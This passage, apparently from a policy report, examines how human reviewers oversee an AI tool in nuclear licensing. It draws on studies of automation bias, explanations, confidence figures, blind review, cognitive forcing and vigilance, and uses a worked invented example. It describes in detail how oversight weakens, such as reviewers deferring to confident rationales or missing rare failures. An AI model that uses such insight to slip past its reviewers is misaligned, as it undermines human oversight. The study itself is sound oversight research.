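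The pattern is plausible. A screener can check the application for a prototype, but no passage settles whether an idea deserves another hour of someone's time, so the screener is less likely to resist a confident paragraph on that question. Nuclear review contains both kinds of question. "Is the dose below the limit?" resembles the first, while "has the applicant provided reasonable assurance?" is closer to the second. A fluent rationale may well have more influence on the second kind.

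More agreement would be welcome if the AI were usually right. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings and found that people shown only the AI's verdict chose better projects than people without AI or people also shown rationales. Their later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups chose better than unaided screeners, but still finds no gain from adding rationales. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the newest version found that bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not, because people given explanations wrongly rejected more projects and made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly refuses bad advice.

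In all three accounts, therefore, the rationale added nothing to quality. They differ on whether an explained recommendation is better than no recommendation, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use such a tool. "Quality" here also means other people's opinion of young ventures, whereas an outdated dose calculation is wrong whatever a panel thinks.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a similar result for a classification task. Varying how persuasive the explanations were did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with a simple prediction, but narratives made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. A study of physicians reported by DHInsights found a modest benefit. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but the physicians' confidence matched their correctness better, so they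 had a better sense of when to be careful.

A rationale is also weak evidence of how the tool reached its finding. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that even a model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, does not faithfully represent its computations.

A regulator also cannot assume that models checking other models would react like people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models overseeing compliance tasks, with the contrary evidence always visible. Elaborate records of the work made some of these overseers confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss more errors. Adding a single label removed part of the effect, which suggests that small details of presentation would also need testing in the Department of Energy's planned reviewing agent.

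### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations sometimes reduce blind acceptance, and whether they do may depend on how much effort it takes to check them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats acceptance as partly a choice about effort. When a task was harder to do alone, people used the explanations and followed fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only predictions. People used explanations less, and followed more wrong predictions, when the explanations were harder to understand. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

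A simple inequality captures the choice. Checking a finding is worth the reviewer's effort if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of the check, p the chance that the finding is wrong and L the loss if a wrong finding gets through, assuming that the check would reveal the error. In the invented case, about one in 182 unflagged requirements is unmet. If a check takes half an hour, it pays only when letting a failure through is as bad as losing 91 hours of work. If a better screen cuts the check to five minutes, the threshold falls to about 15 hours.

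For the public, a reactor failure can easily be worse than 91 hours of lost work. But the reviewer may feel the half-hour spent on the check more keenly, because it counts against the hours her manager estimated. Making the check quicker helps even if her incentives stay the same.

A text explanation is often no easier to check than the original text, which is a problem for licensing. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vasconcelos discusses an earlier reading task in which an AI gave people a summary and an explanation of it. Checking these was as hard as doing the reading, so she was not surprised that people accepted the AI's decision. A 200-word rationale for requirement 212 would save the reviewer little work if testing it meant reading all of section 5.3.

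*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports contrary evidence from another task that involves close reading. It compared four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
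| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so their improvement did not come only from agreeing with it more often. The figures also imply that the AI was right on about 60 per cent of the questions, so these participants outperformed it, while those who saw only its predictions would have done better by always agreeing with it.

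The result is encouraging, but the sample was probably small, since the reported statistics imply about 80 participants across the four groups. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, usually in a paragraph, so a reader can test an explanation against it in about a minute. Requirement 212 would be comparable if the tool showed the dose calculation and both revisions of the layout side by side. With the evidence spread over hundreds of pages, the physicians' and screeners' results seem safer to rely on.

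### When a confidence value is informative

A confidence value is calibrated if, among all findings given a confidence of p, a proportion p are right. In the invented case, the tool is right about 379 of 400 requirements, so if it printed "95 per cent" beside every finding, it would be almost perfectly calibrated overall. But because the number would be the same for every requirement, it would not help the reviewer tell right findings from wrong ones. It would also be too high for the flags, of which 49 per cent are right, and too low for the unflagged requirements, of which 99.4 per cent are met.

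A confidence value is informative only if it separates the findings that are more likely to be wrong from the rest. For example, it would be informative if the tool were less sure about 40 of its 363 "met" findings and both of the failures it missed were among those 40.

| Finding | Number | Right | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet | 37 | 18 | 49% |
| Met, less sure | 40 | 38 | 95% |
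| Met, surer | 323 | 323 | 100% |

The reviewer would find both failures by opening the 40 less certain findings. If she opened the "met" findings in random order, she would need to read about 243 on average to reach the second failure. The benefit comes entirely from separating the less certain findings from the rest, and a real tool might give a missed failure the same high confidence as everything else.

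Confidence figures that are too high are hard to detect. If the tool printed 99 per cent beside the 40 less certain findings, the reviewer would expect at most one error and might not open them. Even a tool that was right 99 per cent of the time would make two or more errors in 40 findings about 6 per cent of the time. One application would therefore be only weak evidence that the figure was wrong, and only if somebody had checked all 40 findings.

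A percentage given by a language model isn't necessarily calibrated. Lane and colleagues had GPT-4 write its reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage, so the earlier text influenced the number. The same prompt could produce a different number on another run. They set a pass mark of 75 per cent to fit the organisers' aim of screening out more than half the applications, and they warn that the scores are "not true probabilities". For a licensing tool, the regulator would have to compare such scores with findings that experts had checked independently, and repeat the comparison for new kinds of reactor.

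The argument for showing confidence is that people who know only a system's overall reliability can't decide case by case whether to follow it. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, a study of instructor pilots using an icing aid, makes this point. There is less evidence that people use confidence figures well. Confidence estimates brought no benefit in the ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues. In the LSAT study, people who saw the AI's probabilities rejected more of its wrong answers than people who saw only its predictions, but they also rejected more of its right answers and were slightly less accurate overall. The probabilities may have made them more doubtful in general without helping them tell which answers were wrong.

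### Warnings about error

A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" has a similar limitation. Skitka's students had such a warning, yet they followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. Because every group received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect, only that it was far from enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a more encouraging result from a health-care experiment, in which a warning reduced errors but did not prevent them entirely.

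One problem with a general warning is that it gives a reviewer no reason to open one section before another. If it prompts her to recheck 36 of the 363 unflagged requirements at random, she will find 0.2 of the two failures on average. A notice that the tool couldn't interpret drawings, with a list of the 12 requirements that depend on them, including 212, would lead her to the outdated dose calculation in at most 12 checks. The briefing that helped participants in the ship experiment was similarly specific.

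Developers need to know a tool's weaknesses to write a specific warning about it. The Department of Energy's remark about Gordian, safety limits and operating ranges could be used as such a warning. A review screen could show it beside every finding that depends on a limit. If it appeared beside all 400 findings, it would soon be as easy to ignore as the general notice.

### Links to sources

A source link helps only if the reviewer opens it and the source could show that the claim is wrong. Even when she opens it, the passage may read the same whether the finding is right or wrong. For example, Section 5.3 does give a dose of 3 units, so a reviewer who follows the link sees the number the tool reported and is reassured. But the calculation would have given the same number before and after the applicant moved the wall.

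Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exactly:

odds of met after reading = odds before × P(passage | met) / P(passage | unmet)

If the passage is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and reading it should not change her opinion. If a link instead showed the revision used in the calculation next to the current one, a mismatch should lower her confidence considerably, because mismatches are much more likely when the calculation is out of date. Finding no mismatch should raise her confidence.

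Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer opens 60 per cent of links, half of the linked sources could expose an error, and she notices the error in 80 per cent of those cases. If these chances are independent, she catches 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, of errors through the links. Persuading her to open every link would raise the figure to 40 per cent. Choosing better sources, so that 90 per cent could expose an error, would raise it to 43 per cent even if she opened no more links than before.

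The Harvard experiment weakly suggests that exploring the material helps. Lane and colleagues found that when the AI explained why a project should fail on factual criteria, screeners who clicked more in the application were more likely to overrule the AI. But these screeners may have clicked more because they already disagreed with it, in which case making everyone click would achieve little.

Links to evidence are least effective at helping reviewers notice omissions. In the NRC's radionuclide example, a link to the owner's list would only have confirmed what the list said, whereas a link to the contents of the spent fuel pool would have given the reviewer something to compare it with. When a finding depends on a list being complete, a tool could also link to a second document for checking the list. For requirement 212, it could link to the drawing register as well as section 5.3.

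## Keeping the human judgement independent

A link to the drawing register gives the reviewer a fair chance of noticing that the dose calculation uses an old layout. But she opens the register only after reading that the tool classified requirement 212 as met. She could judge the requirement before seeing the tool's finding, but that takes longer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends largely on how often she and the tool miss the same failures.

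### The failures that both miss

An unmet requirement gets through the review when the tool and the reviewer both miss it. The chance of this is

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reviewer misses | tool missed)

The last term is the reviewer's miss rate on failures the tool missed. If it equals her miss rate on all failures, her misses are statistically independent of the tool's.

In the invented case, the tool misses 10 per cent of the 20 unmet requirements, and the first hypothetical reviewer, working alone, misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2 per cent (0.10 × 0.20), or 0.4 requirements on average. But if she finds only a quarter of what the tool missed, together they miss 7.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.75), or 1.5 requirements, nearly four times as many.

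Her overall hit rate could be 80 per cent in both situations. In the second, she would find 15.5 of the 18 flagged failures and 0.5 of the two unflagged ones, or 16 of the 20. A manager who knew only that the tool finds 90 per cent of failures and the reviewer 80 per cent could not tell how many both would miss.

Finding only a quarter is not an especially pessimistic assumption. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that in a 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists with moderate experience rated 24.8 per cent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The figures also describe wrong ratings, which are not quite the same as missed cancers.

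### Why working blind is not enough

A reviewer works blind if she judges the evidence without seeing the tool's output. This stops the output from influencing her, but she and the tool can still make the same mistakes, because some failures are hard for both to recognise. For example, 16 of the 20 unmet requirements might be easy to recognise and four might be hard.

| | Easy (16) | Hard (4) | All (20) |
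|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's miss rate | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Blind reviewer's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Average number both miss | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Within each group, the reviewer's misses are independent of the tool's. Across all 20, they are correlated, because most of what the tool misses is hard and the reviewer is bad at the hard ones too. On average, 1.0 requirement per application gets past both, instead of the 0.4 expected if their misses were independent. If seeing the tool's output first would raise this to 1.5, reviewing before seeing it prevents half a missed failure per application, and the other 1.0 still gets through.

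In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, some cancers were probably hard for both the software and the readers to detect. Even readers who never saw the software's marks, and so could not have copied them, recalled the cancers it had left unmarked only about half as often as those it had marked correctly.

A reviewer's judgement is also less independent when she and the tool rely on the same sources. If the application's index wrongly lists revision B as the current layout, a blind reviewer who trusts the index will accept the dose calculation for the same reason the tool does. She may also have learned her job from the precedents that the NRC's technical companion uses for comparison. Reading the same pages more carefully would not help much, but recalculating the dose from the newest drawing could expose an error that section 5.3 does not reveal.

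### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the reviewer think before accepting a recommendation. With judgement before output, the screen for requirement 212 would first show section 5.3 and the regulation. The reviewer would record "met", "unmet" or "undecided", and only then see the tool's finding and decide whether to change her answer. With output on request, the finding would stay hidden until she clicked a button. With an enforced delay, it would appear automatically after a fixed time.

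Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs in an online experiment with 199 participants in the final analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate on the plate. The delay lasted 30 seconds, during which participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

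When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time. People who saw its suggestion immediately did so 8 per cent of the time, and people in the cognitive forcing designs 27 per cent. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Buçinca and her colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, which suggests that people who judged first also ended up well below 49 per cent. If so, some of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion.

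Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with forcing and 56 per cent when the suggestion appeared immediately. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy on the questions the AI got right from about 72 to 67 per cent. People apparently resisted some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

A delay or a request button could fail in licensing. A thirty-second delay is too short for a reviewer to read section 5.3, and over 400 requirements it adds up to more than three hours, which she could spend answering email. With a button, she might get into the habit of clicking it before making her own judgement. Requiring her to judge first at least leaves a record, although she could enter "met" for everything just to reach the next screen.

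*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which professionals who judged first had a different problem. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing it. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71 per cent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 per cent for those who made their own judgement before seeing it. The flag itself also seemed to influence the first group more. They reported 48 per cent of findings just above the 60 per cent confidence line and 20 per cent of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. For radiologists who judged first, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent.

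But the radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments, or about 5 per cent of those that disagreed with its flags, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94 versus 90 per cent). In the invented case, if the reviewer and the tool miss failures independently of each other, the tool flags 3.6 failures that she missed. At a revision rate of 5 per cent, she would correct about 0.2 of them, so although her judgement would be independent, she would gain almost nothing from the tool.

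The study had just eight people in one group, so it could not detect small differences in accuracy. Average time per image was about the same in both groups, at around 190 seconds, though individual times varied widely. For findings that needed immediate care, the order made almost no difference to how many flagged findings the radiologists reported, though they may have looked harder at those findings anyway.

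### The heart-sound study

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a more severe test in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI whose recommendations got steadily worse. Eighteen of the 48 were final-year medical students, and 11 were experienced physicians.

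Each participant worked through 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90 per cent of the time in the first block, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. The researchers had told participants that the AI scored 96 per cent in validation. In the last block they also paired each sound with a visualisation of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could listen again before giving a final answer.

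Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Judging before seeing the recommendation did not prevent the fall. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first.

The first answers in the judging-first group did not become significantly less accurate across the blocks. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so each time a physician switched to its answer, a correct judgement became a wrong one. These physicians could still do the task, but they gave up correct answers after the recommendation appeared.

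The 12.5-point gap is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about -2 to 27 points based on the published standard deviations. The groups' patterns across all four blocks differ statistically significantly, but their average accuracy over the whole experiment does not. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that judging first did not protect these physicians, and weak evidence that it harmed them.

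### Why judging first did not help

The heart sounds were probably harder to check than the meals. When the AI overlooked the bread in a photograph, participants could compare its list of ingredients with the image and see what was missing. A physician who thinks she hears a faint murmur has no such clear evidence against a recommendation of "normal", and replaying the recording may only make her less sure. In licensing, checking for an outdated revision letter is more like checking the list of ingredients, while judging whether the applicant has provided reasonable assurance is more like listening for a faint murmur.

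The stated accuracy also gave physicians a good reason to defer. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time, the AI is right 96 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a sound that must be normal or abnormal, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89 per cent

Deferring would be sensible if the 96 per cent still held, but few of the physicians realised that it did not. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

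Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI. Among those who judged first, initial confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy held up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI, offers some support for this. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

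That relationship is too weak to explain much of the result. In the heart-sound study, confidence in the final answers fell by about a third of a point. If initial confidence fell by a similar amount and the same relationship held, a physician's chance of switching would have risen from, for example, 30 per cent to about 34 per cent. The analysis was also exploratory, and a hard question could make people both less confident and more willing to switch without one causing the other.

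Experience may explain why the veterinary radiologists kept their answers. They had a median of nine years in the job, whereas nearly half the participants in the heart-sound study reported no professional experience. But Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not change their results, so it is at best a partial explanation. The last block was also an extreme case, in which the AI was always wrong and the mismatched pictures may have confused participants. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

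An agency could keep the reviewer's first judgement on record. If she recorded "unmet" and the tool proposed "met", a colleague would have to examine the evidence. In the invented case, this would happen for about 58 of the 400 requirements if errors were independent. None of these experiments tested such a rule, and the colleague might also defer to the tool, but the heart-sound study suggests that the first judgements were worth keeping.

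Recorded first judgements would also help an agency detect a failing tool. The physician who is right 75 per cent of the time would disagree with an AI that is 96 per cent accurate about 27 per cent of the time. If the AI started getting every case wrong, she would disagree with it 75 per cent of the time. She might blame herself, but someone comparing the records of a dozen reviewers would probably notice the change. If the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgements, much of that disagreement might never appear.

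### Questions that challenge a decision

A reflection machine is a program that asks a person questions about a decision she has just made, without proposing answers. For example, a reviewer might mark requirement 212 as met and then see the question "Which revision of the plant layout does this calculation use?" She would have to find the answer herself, and could then keep or change her decision.

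The simplest version shows "Are you sure?" every time, but there is good reason to doubt that this works. In one of Skitka's experiments, half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated aid. They followed as many wrong instructions as those who did not. The prompt was the same for every instruction, like a standing notice about AI error.

A more useful program would search for a fact that fits poorly with the decision and display a question about it. It might do this only when the reviewer had accepted a recommendation very quickly. However, the program can't generate a question about the layout revision unless it has identified the revision as relevant. If the same language model generates both the finding and the question, it may well miss the revision both times. Experts could instead write standing questions for each type of requirement, such as "What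 change to the plant would alter this dose?", which would not depend on the model identifying the relevant fact.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) classifies questions that could serve this purpose, starting with clinical decisions. The taxonomy draws on Socratic questioning and an existing bank of questions about AI explanations. Two medical and three educational researchers gave feedback on its relevance and expected benefits, but that feedback does not show whether the questions improve decisions.

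The experimental evidence is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that AI-generated questions made people's decisions more accurate but made them worse at telling when to rely on the AI. The questions may have made people think more carefully and also more sceptical in general. Another design, which encouraged reflection by asking for feedback, improved neither accuracy nor reliance. For licensing, a few pointed questions on important findings seem worth trying, but there is little case yet for a question after every click.

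### A second reviewer

If one reviewer may defer to the tool, an agency could add another who never sees its output. If errors were independent and each blind reviewer missed 20 per cent of failures, the tool and two blind reviewers would all miss 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.08 failures. With the easy and hard requirements in the table, they would all miss 0.58. That is fewer than the 1.0 left with one blind reviewer, but the second would miss many of the same hard cases as the first. Someone with a different specialism or method of calculation would probably add more than a second person with the same training.

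Studies of flight crews often found discouraging results for second reviewers, but they tested a weaker arrangement. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

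Across all the conditions, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Pairs did no better than individuals, either on these events or on wrong instructions. If two people had missed events independently at the average rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. Only training that described both kinds of error helped. It reduced the wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

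Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group, as a reason a second person might not help. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Making a named person responsible for each judgement might counter social loafing. In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots in two-person crews also made automation-bias errors, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

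Both members of each student pair could see the aid, and the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic. The result shows that adding a person does not by itself add an independent check, but not that a second reviewer working separately and blind would fail.

Seeing the same output makes two people's judgements more alike, even if they never talk to each other. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with one another somewhat more than those who judged first. They scored 0.55, compared with 0.49, on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A manager who sees two signatures on a finding might therefore take the agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

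Keeping a second reviewer blind to the tool's conclusion takes more than hiding a panel on her screen. The conclusion could also reach her through a colleague's draft evaluation or through a question to the applicant that the tool had suggested. She could even guess it before reading a section if she knew that she was sent only sections marked for light review.

### Allocating readers by risk

Having a second person read everything is expensive, and a large Swedish trial suggests it is not always necessary. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 to two. The radiologists also had the AI's help in finding cancers.

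Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Their main measure was interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

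| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 per cent reduction in AusDoc's headline is the difference between the two rates of interval cancer, but chance could easily account for it, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the result met that standard. The improvement in sensitivity is clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

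This trial is much stronger evidence than any of the small experiments, because it comes from ordinary screening with real patients and measures what the readers missed. It shows that an organisation can reduce human reading, and direct more of it to high-risk cases, with good outcomes. The readers had the AI's support, though, and the trial did not compare seeing its output early with seeing it late, so it doesn't show that they judged independently.

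A licensing agency would also have trouble copying the allocation rule. A risk score can send high-scoring cases to a second reader, but failures that the tool has missed will mostly have low scores. In the Swedish arrangement, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could catch cancers the tool had missed. Cancers that everyone missed could also be identified later, since most interval cancers come to light within about two years, while an undetected fault in a safety case may stay hidden for longer.

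It would be safer for people to decide which findings get a second reading, based on what would happen if the finding were wrong. Findings on radiation doses to workers would get a blind second reader even if the tool reported high confidence that the requirement was met, but a disputed page reference flagged by the tool would not need one. Every section would still have at least one human reader.

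### When blind review is worth the time

Blind review loses the time that the tool would otherwise save. If seeing the output first shortens the work on each requirement by ten minutes, judging all 400 blind would take an extra 67 hours. In the example with easy and hard requirements, blind review would reduce the failures that get through from 1.5 to 1.0, so finding each additional failure would take about 133 extra hours.

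More generally, an extra c hours of blind work on a requirement is worth paying for if

c < m × g × L

where m is the chance that the requirement is unmet and the tool has missed it, g is the improvement in the reviewer's chance of finding such a failure when she works blind, and L is the loss, in hours, if it gets through. In the example, m is 2 in 400 and g is 0.25.

The value of m varies most with the type of application. If the tool missed half of the 20 failures in an application for an unfamiliar reactor, m would be 10 in 400, and the time needed to find each additional failure would drop to about 27 hours. An agency therefore has more reason to use blind review when a tool is new or is applied to a design unlike those it has been tested on. Stein's proposal would limit blind first judgements to safety-significant findings, for which L is large.

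The reviewer's own ability determines g. If she would not recognise an outdated layout without help, she gains nothing by working blind, and the agency would do better to find another specialist. The gain also disappears if she drops her first answer as soon as the tool disagrees, as many of the physicians evidently did.

Early access to a good tool can also improve decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 85 per cent when they used an AI as a first opinion, 82 per cent when they used it as a second opinion, and 75 per cent without it. The difference between first and second opinion was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so following it was usually a good policy.

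For routine requirements on a familiar reactor, where the tool has a tested record and mistakes would be easy to correct later, showing the reviewer the tool's output first is probably the better use of her time. For requirement 212, the agency should have her make a judgement before she sees the output, because workers could receive the higher dose and the answer depends on a drawing the tool can't read. She should start from the current layout, and her first answer should stay on the record even if she later changes her mind.

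## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

Judging requirement 212 before seeing the tool's finding helps only if the reviewer reads section 5.3 carefully and knows how a moved wall affects a dose. She may well read carefully on the first morning of a review, but not by the 300th requirement. Engagement, meaning active examination of the evidence, can decline for at least three reasons. Attention falls during long periods of monitoring, people miss rare problems more often than common ones, and people who use a reliable machine come to see checking as wasted effort. Over a longer period, they may also lose the skills that checking requires.

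### Attention during a long watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's influential 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is about people who supervise automatic systems. Drawing on earlier research on watchkeeping, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect unlikely events, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

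The half-hour limit may not apply directly to documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in watchkeeping experiments look for brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. A licensing reviewer's text also stays in place, so she can reread a page if her mind has wandered.

A reviewer has to notice when her mind has wandered. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer's mind has plenty of opportunity to wander during hundreds of pages in which nearly everything is sound.

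### Rare problems

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even in a short task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

Experts are affected too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. They missed fewer when they read the same scans in a session where half had cancer.

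How often each kind of problem appears matters, as well as how often problems appear overall. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. In the invented licensing case, 5 per cent of requirements are unmet, but a dose calculation based on an outdated layout might appear only once in several applications.

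Some of this decline is a sensible response to the odds. Under the bell-curve model introduced earlier, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = ln[(1 - p) / (pR)] / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the proportion of requirements that are unmet, and R is how many times worse a missed failure is than a needless question. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2.12, like the two hypothetical reviewers, and treats both errors as equally bad, so that R is 1.

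| Requirements unmet | Best criterion | Failures she finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% |
| 5% | 1.39 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 8% |

In the last row, she would be right about 99.5 per cent of the time and still miss more than nine failures in ten. To keep her criterion at zero, she would have to treat a missed failure as 19 times as bad as a needless question when 5 per cent of requirements are unmet, and 199 times as bad when 0.5 per cent are. A manager who praises her for overall accuracy, or complains about needless questions, encourages her to give missed failures less weight.

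People move their criterion in the same direction, although they don't calculate it this way. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that experiments consistently find a more cautious criterion when targets are rare, but that results differ on whether sensitivity also falls.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) disputes how serious the problem is. When targets are rare, people get into the habit of answering quickly, and many misses are hasty responses that they can correct if the experiment lets them. Chen and Howe reply that letting people correct their answers does not remove the effect in harder searches. A button for undoing a hasty "met" would be easy to add and worth having, but it would help only a reviewer who realised her mistake, and an outdated layout probably wouldn't alert her to it.

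### A tool that is nearly always right

Reliable automation can reduce checking within minutes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared how well people detected automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and when it varied. After about 20 minutes, people with constantly reliable automation detected substantially fewer failures than people with variable automation. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

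This is probably because varying reliability gave people visible reasons to keep checking. A licensing tool's reliability may also vary a lot, for example if it does worse on drawings than on text, but the reviewer rarely learns what it missed, so its reliability will seem constant to her. Having only one document to read is limited reassurance, since automation bias also occurs when people have a single task.

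Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found a similar pattern among professionals. He hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, and improved as they went along. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

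A regulator would be rash to buy a worse tool just to give reviewers a reason to check its work. In the invented case, the tool misses two of 20 failures, and if the reviewer finds a quarter of what it misses, an average of 1.5 get past both. A tool that missed four would let fewer through only if the reviewer found more than 62.5 per cent of them. If she still found only a quarter, three would get through, twice as many as before. Other ways of giving her a reason to check carry less risk.

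The form of help may also affect reliance. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help that gave instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), which appears to summarize the same research, reports that people relied more over time on help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

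The article gives no figures for the size of the effect, but its practical point is sound. An agency that finds reviewers catching a tool's mistakes in the first week has learned little about how they will behave after a year. Spatola also argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to defer to the tool, which suggests that training alone won't be enough.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

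Bainbridge's main concern was that automation removes the practice its supervisor needs. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

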